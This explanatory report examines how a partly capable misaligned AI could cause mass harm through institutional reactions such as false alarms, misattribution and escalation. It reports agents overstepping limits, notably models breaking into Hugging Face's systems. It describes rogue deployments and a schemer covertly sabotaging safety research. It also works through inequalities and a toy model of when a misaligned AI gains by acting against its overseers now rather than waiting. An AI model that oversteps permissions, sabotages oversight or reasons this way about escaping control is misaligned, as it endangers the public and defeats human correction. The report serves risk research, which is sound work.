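# How partly capable misaligned AI could cause large harm through human institutions before it is stopped

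## What the question is and the terms it needs

A partly capable misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues something its developers and users did not want and can do serious damage in some domains, but cannot keep control against a determined human response. It could still cause mass harm before people stop it, because people and machines react to what it does, and their reactions can do more damage than the original act. For example, an intrusion into a military network may be easy to repair but still start a war if the army that finds it interprets it as the start of an attack.

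The better-known worry about advanced AI is takeover, in which an AI system or group of systems gains lasting control that humans cannot reverse. Much of the concrete writing on the subject describes harm that stops short of takeover. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 130 works and found 12 scenarios detailed enough to estimate an economic cost. Four ended in human extinction, and the other eight in severe damage that humans could eventually contain. In one of the eight, from the research institute RAND, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. Operators take the affected systems offline, the AI resists removal, and recovery takes a long time.

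### Agents and misalignment

AI agents matter most to this question. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model with software that connects it to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account, so that it can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

Developers train an agent by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what it will do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes two ways this goes wrong. First, the goal that developers set may be a poor proxy for the one they intended. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people grading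 them, but their answers were not correct more often. Second, a system may learn the wrong thing from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place.

Neither case requires hostility or consciousness. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) extends this point to catastrophic risk in general. A system's capabilities, the permissions its operators give it and the safeguards around it matter more than anything resembling a motive.

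Researchers do not agree on what "misaligned" means. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates several senses, including one, rooted in the fear of takeover, in which a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the word for a system that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, where "knowing" is loose enough to include learned biases. For harm that passes through institutions, a broad definition works best, one that covers both lasting unwanted goals and forbidden ways of finishing a task. An agent that breaks into a database to complete an honest assignment may have no plans beyond the assignment, but the database's owner still faces an intrusion. The question is already practical, since OpenAI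 reported that in July 2026 its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to solve a cybersecurity test.

Misalignment also differs from loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that alignment with the developer is enough for control but not necessary. Good security can keep a misaligned system under control.

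### Why capability is uneven

Some human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can break into a well-defended network, for example, can usually also plan a week ahead. AI abilities don't go together in the same way, and Bengio and colleagues call them "jagged". In early 2026 the leading systems wrote code and answered expert-level science questions, but struggled to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. Particular gaps like these close quickly. Bengio and colleagues also report that the length of task agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

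This unevenness matters because an AI needs fewer abilities to do harm than to take and keep control. Takeover would require many abilities together, including deception, evading oversight, long-range planning and self-replication, and all of them would have to work over long periods in real environments. One strong skill, such as finding security flaws, may be enough to do damage if the system can reach something important.

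METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives a measured example of partial capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied whether the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set up a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps working on its own and no person has approved it or knows about it. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. According to Secure AI Now's commentary, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the agents lacked the strategic judgment and reliability to withstand a serious investigation. A heading in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* calls them "Brilliant idiots in data centres". The assessment is limited because any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently before publication.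 METR also expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to grow substantially within months. "Partly capable" therefore describes what a system can do against the defenses in place at a given date.

It also leaves out where the system is deployed. Bengio and colleagues say the danger depends partly on how critical the surrounding processes are, what the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. The same model is a minor risk when it answers customers' questions and a much larger one when it can issue commands to a power grid. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that fairly limited systems can create hard control problems if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

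### How much harm counts as large

California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced models, offers a usable threshold. The text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model might materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

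"Materially contribute" suits this problem because it allows for damage that an institution adds to what the model did. "Single incident" fits less well, because if a model breaks into a command network and a war follows three weeks later, people could disagree about whether that was one incident or several.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) set a similar threshold in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* by comparing AI events to natural disasters. They count an AI event as a catastrophe if its deaths, injuries or property damage match those of a major natural disaster, by which they mean at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They consider this consistent with both the California law and the top tier of China's natural disaster relief plan. Stix and colleagues set their threshold at about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted figure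 from a 2011 United States assessment of national risks.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses a much higher threshold, reserving "catastrophic" for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people. The lower threshold is better for studying harm through institutions, because a cascade that stops at sixty deaths and one that goes on to sixty million may begin in the same way. But "large harm" then covers everything from a serious failure in one hospital network to a nuclear war, and evidence about the low end is little help in estimating how likely the high end is.

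### Takeover, misuse and ordinary faults

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses that distinction as the first level of its classification. In the first case, humans need plans for containing the system, removing the threat and recovering afterwards. In the second, no response plan helps, and only earlier preparation could have helped. Harm from a partly capable system belongs to the first case, because humans can still regain control. The open question is how much they lose before they do, including through their own countermeasures.

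The border between impossible and costly cases can move. Gruetzemacher argues that better security engineering, such as fitting energy infrastructure with physical shutdown switches that only humans can operate, could turn some impossible cases into costly ones. More capable AI has the opposite effect.

The border also blurs because stopping the AI and stopping the harm are separate tasks. Stix and colleagues include both in their definition of an event's persistence, which covers the difficulty of preventing the system from doing anything further and the difficulty of interrupting the process it has already set off. An operator might shut down an agent within the hour while the bombing it provoked continues for months. Their graph cannot show such a case, because it uses a single estimate of economic cost for both severity and persistence, and this case is high in severity but low in the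 first part of persistence. In principle, the harm could be permanent even if no AI holds power at the end. Sienicki and Sienicki caution against assuming that it would be, because people live in many places and under different conditions, and even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically end in extinction.

Misuse is easier to separate, at least in theory. Shah and colleagues sort AI risks by what drives them. In misuse, a person directs the system to do harm, as when a hacker uses it to attack infrastructure. In misalignment, the system acts against its developer's intent. A mistake is harm that the system did not know it would cause. Their example is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing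 any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

Shah and colleagues add that real scenarios will often mix these. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of a company. An outsider can also hijack a well-behaved agent by hiding instructions in a web page that it reads (prompt injection). In the first hours of an incident, responders may be unable to tell whether an agent is hijacked, misaligned or just faulty, and an institution's first reaction will probably be much the same in all three cases. The history of ordinary software faults is therefore evidence about how institutions will first react, but not about how often AI systems will be misaligned.

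This report concerns harm that begins with misalignment and grows as a structural risk, two problems that research has tended to treat separately. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks from their work because these are harder for a developer to address. Gruetzemacher distinguishes "adversarial" loss of control, where a system works against its operators, from "accidental" loss of control, where interacting systems outpace human oversight, and he recommends different responses to each. He allows that the two can overlap. A misaligned agent that sets off a chain of automated reactions is an example.

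### The terms for what happens in between

In this report, an institution is an organisation, such as an army, an exchange, a hospital network or a ministry, together with its rules, habits and automated systems. Harm grows when an institution responds badly to a signal. The signal may be a false alarm, which warns of an event that is not happening. Staff are more likely to believe it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Staff may also misattribute a real event, which means blaming the wrong actor, such as a rival state for something an AI system did. If one side then sees the other's action as more hostile than intended, the conflict can grow through inadvertent escalation.

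How far the harm spreads depends partly on detection delay, the time between the first harmful action and the moment when someone able to stop it understands it. It also depends on tight coupling, which means that parts of a system rely on each other so closely that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Backup safeguards may not help if they share a weakness. Engineers call it common-cause failure when a single cause makes safeguards that should be independent fail together. Bengio and colleagues describe a version of this in AI, where several agents built on the same underlying model may fail in the same way.

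A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses a system when it moves outside set limits. Containment is the wider task of limiting what an AI system can reach and, if it misbehaves, ending its access and undoing its effects. A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, whether because of a safeguard or luck.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Most of the evidence concerns only one step in this chain at a time. Theory addresses why a system that would lose might still act. The records of nuclear false alarms, flash crashes and cyber incidents show how institutions respond to disturbances, usually ones that involved no misaligned AI. Incident reports from 2025 and 2026 describe agents that acted without permission. Controlled experiments test AI systems in invented situations, including simulated wars and markets, while crisis exercises and expert estimates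 deal with events that nobody has yet seen. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each causal step needs its own evidence.

Uuk and colleagues systematically reviewed the experimental evidence, grading 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control. They asked whether each study measured what it set out to measure, covered the property fully and would hold outside the laboratory. No study scored high on holding outside the laboratory. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They found the evidence on self-replication contradictory enough to call it "speculative". The review covers models only up to mid-2025, and they note that researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous properties both realistically and responsibly.

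These findings are stronger evidence against takeover than against the lesser harm. A system that cannot copy itself to new machines is unlikely to keep control, but it can still corrupt a database or trigger an alarm. The experiments were artificial, which weakens the evidence about both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a compatible view of newer work, treating it as early evidence about component capabilities and not as proof that current systems can cause full loss of control.

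No known case includes every step from a misaligned system, through an institution's reaction, to a catastrophe. When Stix and colleagues compared their scenarios with real events in late 2025, they found none that had reached their $1.4 billion threshold. Any judgment about the danger therefore has to combine steps that researchers have observed separately, often in different decades and with different machines.

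## Why an AI that would lose might still act

A system that cannot keep control against a determined human response has an obvious reason not to provoke one, since its developers would probably shut it down or retrain it. There are four reasons why it might act anyway. It may have no plan for power and simply overstep its limits while pursuing a task. It may overestimate its chances. It may expect its developers to retrain or replace it soon, which makes waiting costly. Or it may value success so highly that even a small chance seems worth taking. (Here "expect" and "value" describe only how a system ranks its options.)

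### Overstepping without a plan for power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described what a deliberate bid for power would require. The AI must make plans and carry them out, and the plans it considers must include seizing power. It must also care about some outcome in the world over a period long enough to gain power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, might benefit from hacking into extra computers but might not have time. Finally, the bid must look better to the AI than its best alternative.

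Overstepping requires much less. An agent that breaks into a database to finish an assignment never compares acting with waiting. It isn't planning a conflict with humanity, so the prospect of losing one doesn't deter it. Overstepping is the best supported of the four reasons, because in 2025 and 2026 agents repeatedly broke rules to finish tasks, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

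*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect failures that are not part of a larger plan. It divides models' errors into a consistent part, which a model pursuing the wrong goal would produce, and a part that varies from one attempt to the next. Larger models were more consistent in some experiments and less in others, so scale alone seems unlikely to remove the erratic part. The paper suggests that future AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. That would make takeover less likely, but such accidents can still kill people.

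### Overestimating the chance of success

Current agents overestimate their own abilities. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three leading models 100 software tasks and asked agents built on the same models to estimate the chance of success. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the tasks, but when it reviewed the finished work, its average estimate was 77%. Newer models have the same problem. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models for an estimate before they started work. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41.

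Overconfidence matters here only if it affects what a system does. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this by offering models nine coding contracts in a row. A model could decline a contract at no cost or accept it and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. All the models stayed overconfident after repeated failures. Their decisions were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so the models accepted contracts they should have declined.

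Some models did become more careful. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half. Its confidence had fallen only somewhat, but because it was risk-averse, it declined many more contracts. A system that fails at something small may therefore hold back from something larger.

These experiments all used coding tasks, and none measured how well a system can judge its chance of evading its overseers. Barkan and colleagues suggest measuring this next. Kaddour and colleagues also found that overconfidence fell by up to 15 points when agents were told to look for bugs rather than to check whether the work was correct. A system that looked for flaws in its own plan might judge its chances better than these averages imply.

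### Acting now or waiting

A short forum post, *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?*, argues that a misaligned AI near human level should act early even though it might fail. Its developers may discard it after testing, and more capable systems that probably won't share its goals are on the way.

The argument can be written as an inequality. Let p₀ be the system's estimate of its chance of success now, and p_T its estimate of the chance it would have after waiting T years. Let r be the yearly risk that its developers replace it or change its goals. If failure costs the system nothing, acting now is better when

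p₀ > (1 − r)^T × p_T

Suppose the system has a 2% chance of succeeding if it acts now and would have a 10% chance in three years. If the yearly risk of replacement is 20%, it has a 51% chance of lasting three years, so waiting gives it a 5.1% chance of succeeding overall and is better than acting now. If the yearly risk is 50%, it has a 12.5% chance of lasting that long, so waiting gives it a 1.25% chance and acting now is better. The two options are equal at a yearly risk of about 42%.

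Replacement is less of a threat if the successor has the same goals. If half of all replacements would pursue the system's goals equally well, a 50% yearly risk of replacement amounts to a 25% yearly risk of replacement by a system that would not. Waiting is then worth 4.2%, so the system should wait after all.

Failure may also have a cost. Carlsmith's framework includes how much a system dislikes failed attempts, how much it dislikes the steps it would have to take, and how satisfied it would be if it behaved. Let V be the value of success and C the cost of failure, both measured against a value of zero for complying or being replaced. The system should then act now only when

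p₀V − (1 − p₀)C > max(0, (1 − r)^T × [p_T V − (1 − p_T)C])

With V at 100 and the risk of replacement still 50%, a C of 1 makes acting now worth 1.02 and waiting worth 1.14, so even this small penalty for failure reverses the decision. If C is 3, acting now is worth −0.94, which is worse than complying forever. The case for acting on a 2% chance is therefore fragile unless failing is hardly worse for the system than complying.

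A system that valued success enormously would meet that condition, because C would be tiny compared with V. This is the usual picture of an AI that would gamble everything on a one-in-a-million chance. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested were generally averse to risk, but the stakes were a dollar at a time, so this is only weak evidence against that picture. Valuing success highly doesn't give a system a reason to gamble early, because V cancels out of the simpler inequality. To act early, it also needs a reason to think that its chances won't last.

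Overconfidence can change when a system acts. If the system overestimates its chances of success now and later by the same factor, the simpler inequality does not change. But if it adds 15 percentage points to both, it compares 17% now with 25% later, and the risk of replacement at which it should act falls from about 42% to 12%. The system facing a 20% risk would then act when it ought to wait.

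### Which system would move first

With many misaligned systems, the first attempt comes from whichever is willing to act soonest, even if most would wait. In 2024 a pseudonymous blogger built a toy model of this with 1,000 hostile AI systems. Each system estimates how many years of preparation it needs for a good chance of victory, such as 80%, and attacks once that time has passed. The estimates average 10 years, which is the right answer, with a standard deviation of 2 years. In repeated runs, the first attack most often came after about 3.8 years, far too early to succeed.

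Among 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest is on average about 3.24 standard deviations below the mean. Here that is 6.5 years before the mean, so the first attack comes at about year 3.5 on average. The most likely time is slightly later, at year 3.8, which matches the simulation. With only ten systems, the first attack would still come about three years early on average.

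A second version released the systems one after another over five years. The preparation needed fell from 10 years for the earliest systems to 1 year for the latest, and later systems estimated it more accurately. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. The result reversed when the releases were spread over 50 years and the earliest systems needed a century of preparation. Even the most reckless early systems were still preparing when much better ones arrived and succeeded.

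The weakest assumption is that the systems err independently. Copies of one model have the same training and would probably make many of the same mistakes. If 90% of the total variance of 4 is shared, individual differences account for only 0.4, which is a standard deviation of 0.63 years. The first mover is then about 2 years ahead of the group's average estimate, instead of 6.5. The whole group may still be wrong, because the shared error has a standard deviation of 1.9 years. But the chance of an attack before year 4 falls to about 2%, and in roughly one case in seven even the first mover would be on time or late.

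Research suggests that current models share many errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions with known answers. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some of this correlation comes from the questions, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The table applies these figures to the toy model, treating the correlation as the share of variance that the systems have in common.

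| Shared part of the variance | How early the first mover is, apart from the shared error | Average year of first attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 6.5 years | 3.5 |
| 20% (typical of human forecasters) | 5.8 years | 4.2 |
| 77% (the AI models in Spiro) | 3.1 years | 6.9 |
| 90% (a guess for copies of one model) | 2.0 years | 8.0 |

Other studies find shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests, and that more accurate models agreed more. Kaddour and colleagues found that their three models all predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the researchers told the models to look for problems, agreement fell to 44%. Different instructions can therefore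 make systems less alike, so copies of one model working in different companies may differ more than their common origin suggests.

Shared errors would also leave people less time to learn from the first failed attack before many other systems acted. In the original model, the first attack comes more than six years before the typical system is ready to act. With 90% shared variance, the gap is about two years. However, the toy model uses a normal distribution, which makes extreme estimates very rare. Human estimates on comparably hard questions can differ by a factor of ten or more, and if AI estimates did too, some systems might act almost at once.

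### Reasons to wait or comply

The model also assumes that all the systems are hostile and intend to attack eventually. Carlsmith's earlier report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), examines "schemers", systems that behave well during training in order to gain power later. A schemer can act like a well-behaved system until a very clear opportunity appears. Sabotage before then is optional and risky, much as sabotaging the Manhattan Project was harder for a spy than pretending to be loyal. But waiting is also risky, because a schemer that does good safety research in the meantime may help humans to stop it.

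A partly capable system might not be this patient. It would need lasting goals and a good estimate of its own chances, and current agents do not make good estimates. Many commercial tasks take hours or days, and Carlsmith sees no strong commercial argument for AI systems that plan over unlimited periods, although training could produce them by accident. If few systems have fixed long-term goals, few would act to avoid replacement or take risks for a distant gain. Overstepping would then be the main danger, since it needs no goal beyond the task.

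A weak schemer might also mostly comply. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, considers systems with less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. It describes one that knows it cannot take over and expects its developers to replace it. The system finds security flaws in its data centre but sees no promising way to use them, so it does its work and occasionally sabotages safety research in ways that are hard to notice. It never attempts a takeover, and nobody learns that it was misaligned until a more capable successor takes over.

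### Bargaining between AI and humanity

A weak system might also make a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies a standard political science model in which war is puzzling because it destroys things both sides want.

Two sides, A and B, compete for a pot of resources. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the war destroys a share d of the pot. Fighting is therefore worth p(1 − d) of the pot to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. If A has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the pot, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot to A. The two values always add up to less than the whole pot, so some division is better for both sides than fighting.

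The same holds for a weak AI. If it has a 2% chance of winning and war would still destroy 20% of the pot, fighting is worth 1.6% of the pot to the AI and 78.4% to humanity. Any deal that gives the AI between 1.6% and 21.6% leaves both better off than fighting would. Most of that range comes from the damage the AI could do, rather than its chance of winning.

Goldstein argues that two kinds of problem could prevent such a deal. One is an information failure, in which the sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI believes its chance of winning is 30%. It will demand at least 24% of the pot, but humans who put its chance at 2% will offer no more than 21.6%. With these costs of war, bargaining fails once the AI's estimate exceeds the humans' by more than 25 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B, the most overconfident model in *Blind Spots*, was overconfident by more than that, but about coding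 rather than conflict.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect large disagreements about who would win. AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody can fully interpret how AI systems reach decisions, and there has never been a war between humans and AI to learn from. Both sides also have reason to bluff, and humans may put their chance of victory at 100% because they assume that AI systems will always be docile.

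The other kind is a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but neither can trust the other to keep it. If one side is growing stronger, it may demand better terms later, so the other side has a reason to fight now. In Goldstein's account, AI is the rising side and humanity may be tempted to strike first. A single model that expects to be replaced is instead the declining side, and it faces the same choice between acting now and waiting as in the inequality above. Some deals would themselves shift power. For example, an AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation.

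Commitment problems can also make a conflict harder to limit once it has begun. Goldstein describes a game in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In human wars, shared customs and visible boundaries, such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, help create that expectation. AI systems may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may be inside human cities, so there may be no obvious limits for both sides to observe.

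The model fits partly capable systems only loosely. Goldstein limits it to AI with roughly human-level power and assumes that both sides mostly act rationally. The model also assumes that the two sides bargain, and an agent that breaks rules to finish a task is not bargaining.

Acting might be less attractive to AI systems that could bargain for better terms. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AI systems make contracts and hold property, partly to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Redwood Research suggests a foundation that would hold money for an AI and spend it on the AI's aims, within limits, if the AI revealed its misalignment and stopped sabotaging its developers. In the numerical case above, with no penalty for failure, acting now on a 2% chance was worth 2 out of 100, so a fully trusted deal worth slightly more than 2 would be better. If the AI saw only a one-in-four chance that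 humans would keep the deal, it would have to be worth more than 8. Redwood Research therefore sees making human promises credible as the main obstacle.

### Whether failed attempts would come first

Researchers also disagree about whether weak systems will fail visibly before strong ones succeed. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. They think any warning would almost certainly come from a much less capable AI, and that people might draw the wrong lesson from it. After an AI-assisted terrorist attack, for example, companies might argue that they need to build smarter AI faster to defend against the next one.

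The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees in the discussion of his post *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*. He expects AI systems to become more capable and more widely used over many generations, with failures that grow along the way. He thinks a generation that cannot do its other tasks perfectly is unlikely to hide its aims perfectly to help a later one. He thinks that if humanity fails, it will be because it "had many shots and missed them all".

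His critics reply that good behaviour from systems too weak to take over is little evidence of how systems that could take over would behave. But one critic grants that an AI with a 10% chance of success might try early because it expects stronger rivals to emerge.

The two sides are partly talking about different systems. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with an AI that would win, and they accept that a weaker one might cause a disaster first. Barak's argument is about the weaker systems, and the evidence on overconfidence and overstepping supports it. That evidence does not support the stronger claim that every dangerous system will reveal itself, because a system patiently hiding its aims would look the same from outside as a well-behaved one. A failed attempt could also do great harm. The forum post that calls for weak systems to act despite the risk of failure includes a hypothetical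 plan that goes wrong and "only" kills 100,000 people.

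## How institutions turn a small disturbance into a large harm

An AI system that tries something and fails, or oversteps its limits to finish a task, may do little direct damage. Institutions can enlarge that damage in four ways. Officials may act on false information. Automated processes may pass the effect on to other systems. The victim may blame another state or group. Panic, shutdowns or retaliation in response may do more harm than the AI did.

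### The four routes

If an AI system alters or delays data that officials rely on, they may react to an event that isn't happening. Staff see a false reading and believe it, perhaps because of automation bias. Their superiors think they have no time to check, and take a step they cannot undo. The early steps of this sequence happened in Cold War false alarms of nuclear attack, without any AI, but people stopped before the last one. Officials can break the sequence by checking a second source of information, if they have time and the AI has not affected that source too.

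A disturbance can also spread without any human decision. An agent places an order or changes a setting, other software accepts this as valid input and reacts, and its reaction becomes input for further software. Automated trading programs reacted to one another in this way during the "flash crash" of 2010. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same process in infrastructure, where electricity supports communications, communications support logistics, and logistics support food supply and health care. Damage is harder to contain once it reaches the things people need for repairs. A communications failure, for example, slows the repair crews, which makes the failure last longer. But some reactions dampen a disturbance, so a connection between two systems doesn't prove that a failure will spread from one to the other.

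Misattribution starts with a real intrusion by an AI agent. Investigators look for someone with a motive, and a rival state has one. Leaders who feel pressure to respond may name the rival before the investigation ends. The rival knows it was not responsible, so it sees any punishment as an unprovoked attack. The agent's developer or user could stop this escalation by recognising the activity in its own records and quickly reporting it, although fear of liability may delay the report.

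The response to a disturbance can do harm even if everyone knows that an AI is responsible. A hospital that disconnects its network to contain an intruder may lose access to patients' records. Depositors who hear that an agent has entered their bank's systems may all withdraw their money and cause the collapse they feared. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation with the legal authority and physical means to switch a system off can still find it very hard to do so if it has no other way to provide the service. A fallback that works without the affected system makes shutdown much less disruptive.

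### Accidents in complex systems

The best-known theory of how small faults become disasters comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. As Dulac, Marais and Leveson explain in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), the theory combines tight coupling with "interactive complexity", meaning that parts of a system can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot immediately understand. When a system has both properties, minor faults can combine unexpectedly, and their effects spread before operators work out what is happening. Perrow called the results "normal accidents" because he thought such systems would inevitably have them.

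In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argues that extra safeguards can make a system more dangerous because they add complexity. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concludes that people should not build such systems if an accident would be extremely serious.

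Other researchers replied that some organisations run dangerous operations for years with very few disasters. They called these "high-reliability organisations" and studied two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's summary of their view: "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". Such organisations put safety first, let staff on the spot make decisions within a shared culture, learn from near misses and keep backups.

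Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found dangerous incidents that the more optimistic theory did not predict, and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better.

Dulac and colleagues criticise both sides. They argue that the high-reliability researchers chose systems that were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the airspace into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. The researchers studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert flights. Crews have less slack in combat, and Dulac and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner.

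They object that Perrow considers only one remedy, adding backups, and overlooks ways to make systems simpler or less tightly coupled. They also note that people can limit harm without predicting its cause, as shipbuilders do when they provide lifeboats. Similarly, a hospital can keep its intensive care equipment on a separate network from its billing system without foreseeing what a misaligned agent will do.

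AI agents probably strengthen Perrow's case. An agent that searches for ways to finish a task may find connections that its operators have forgotten, such as an old password that gives access to a live network from a test network. But his theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen or how large they will be. It also concerns systems that break down, whereas the damage in a military crisis depends on what each side thinks the other intends.

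### Fear of a surprise attack

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational sides that both prefer peace could frighten each other into war. In his example, which he develops in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

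Schelling gives peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being attacked by surprise −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some chance, P, of attacking when it should not, through madness or error. If a side that never makes this mistake faces an opponent with a P of 20%, waiting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 and attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it should wait. If the opponent's P is 60%, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking is worth 0.2, so it should attack.

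In general, with h as the value of a successful surprise attack and −h as the value of suffering one, a side should wait as long as

P < 1 − h

With h at 0.5, the limit is 50%, but if h were 0.9, it would be only 10%. A disturbance that raised one side's estimate of P from 5% to 15% would be enough to start a war if h were 0.9, but not if h were 0.5.

Schelling found no gradual spiral in this model. If both sides know both values of P, either one of the values is high enough to justify an attack or neither is, and worrying about the other side's worry doesn't change that. But an AI system acting without orders would undermine the assumption that both sides know both values. A government that finds an intrusion may raise its estimate of P, while its rival doesn't know about the intrusion and sees no reason for alarm.

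A spiral does appear once the model includes fallible warning systems. Such a system can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse. For a given budget, reducing one error tends to increase the other. A side that becomes more afraid of attack will therefore usually accept more false alarms, which raises the chance that it will attack by mistake. The other side then has more to fear and does the same.

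The size of the spiral depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose an outside event raises side A's chance of a mistaken attack by 1 percentage point, and whenever one side's chance rises, the other's rises by half as much in response. A's chance ends up 1.3 points higher and B's 0.7. If the reaction is 90% instead of half, the increases are about 5.3 and 4.7 points. If each side fully matches the other, the chances keep rising without levelling off. These reaction rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

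Schelling thought two sides could gain by agreeing to make their warning systems less sensitive. But neither side can observe how long the other will wait for certainty in an emergency.

Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, emphasized what leaders do after a disturbance: "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A country whose weapons could survive a first strike can wait for better evidence, and its enemy, knowing this, can be calmer too. Keeping some bombers in the air might therefore cause more accidents but make accidental war less likely. Schelling also warned that if a scare puts both sides on high alert, the first to relax risks attack, but staying on alert makes further false alarms more likely.

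### Escalation without intent

The political scientist Barry Posen studied how a conventional war could become nuclear without either side planning it. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), he argued that leaders must recognise the pressures to escalate to avoid making decisions they do not want to make. His book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992) treats escalation as something that naturally accompanies conventional fighting, rather than a mindless accident or a deliberate choice.

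Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, summarises Posen's three main causes of inadvertent escalation. The first is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second is the "fog of war", in which commanders have incomplete and confusing information. The third is offensive military planning, which pushes forces towards targets that the enemy considers vital.

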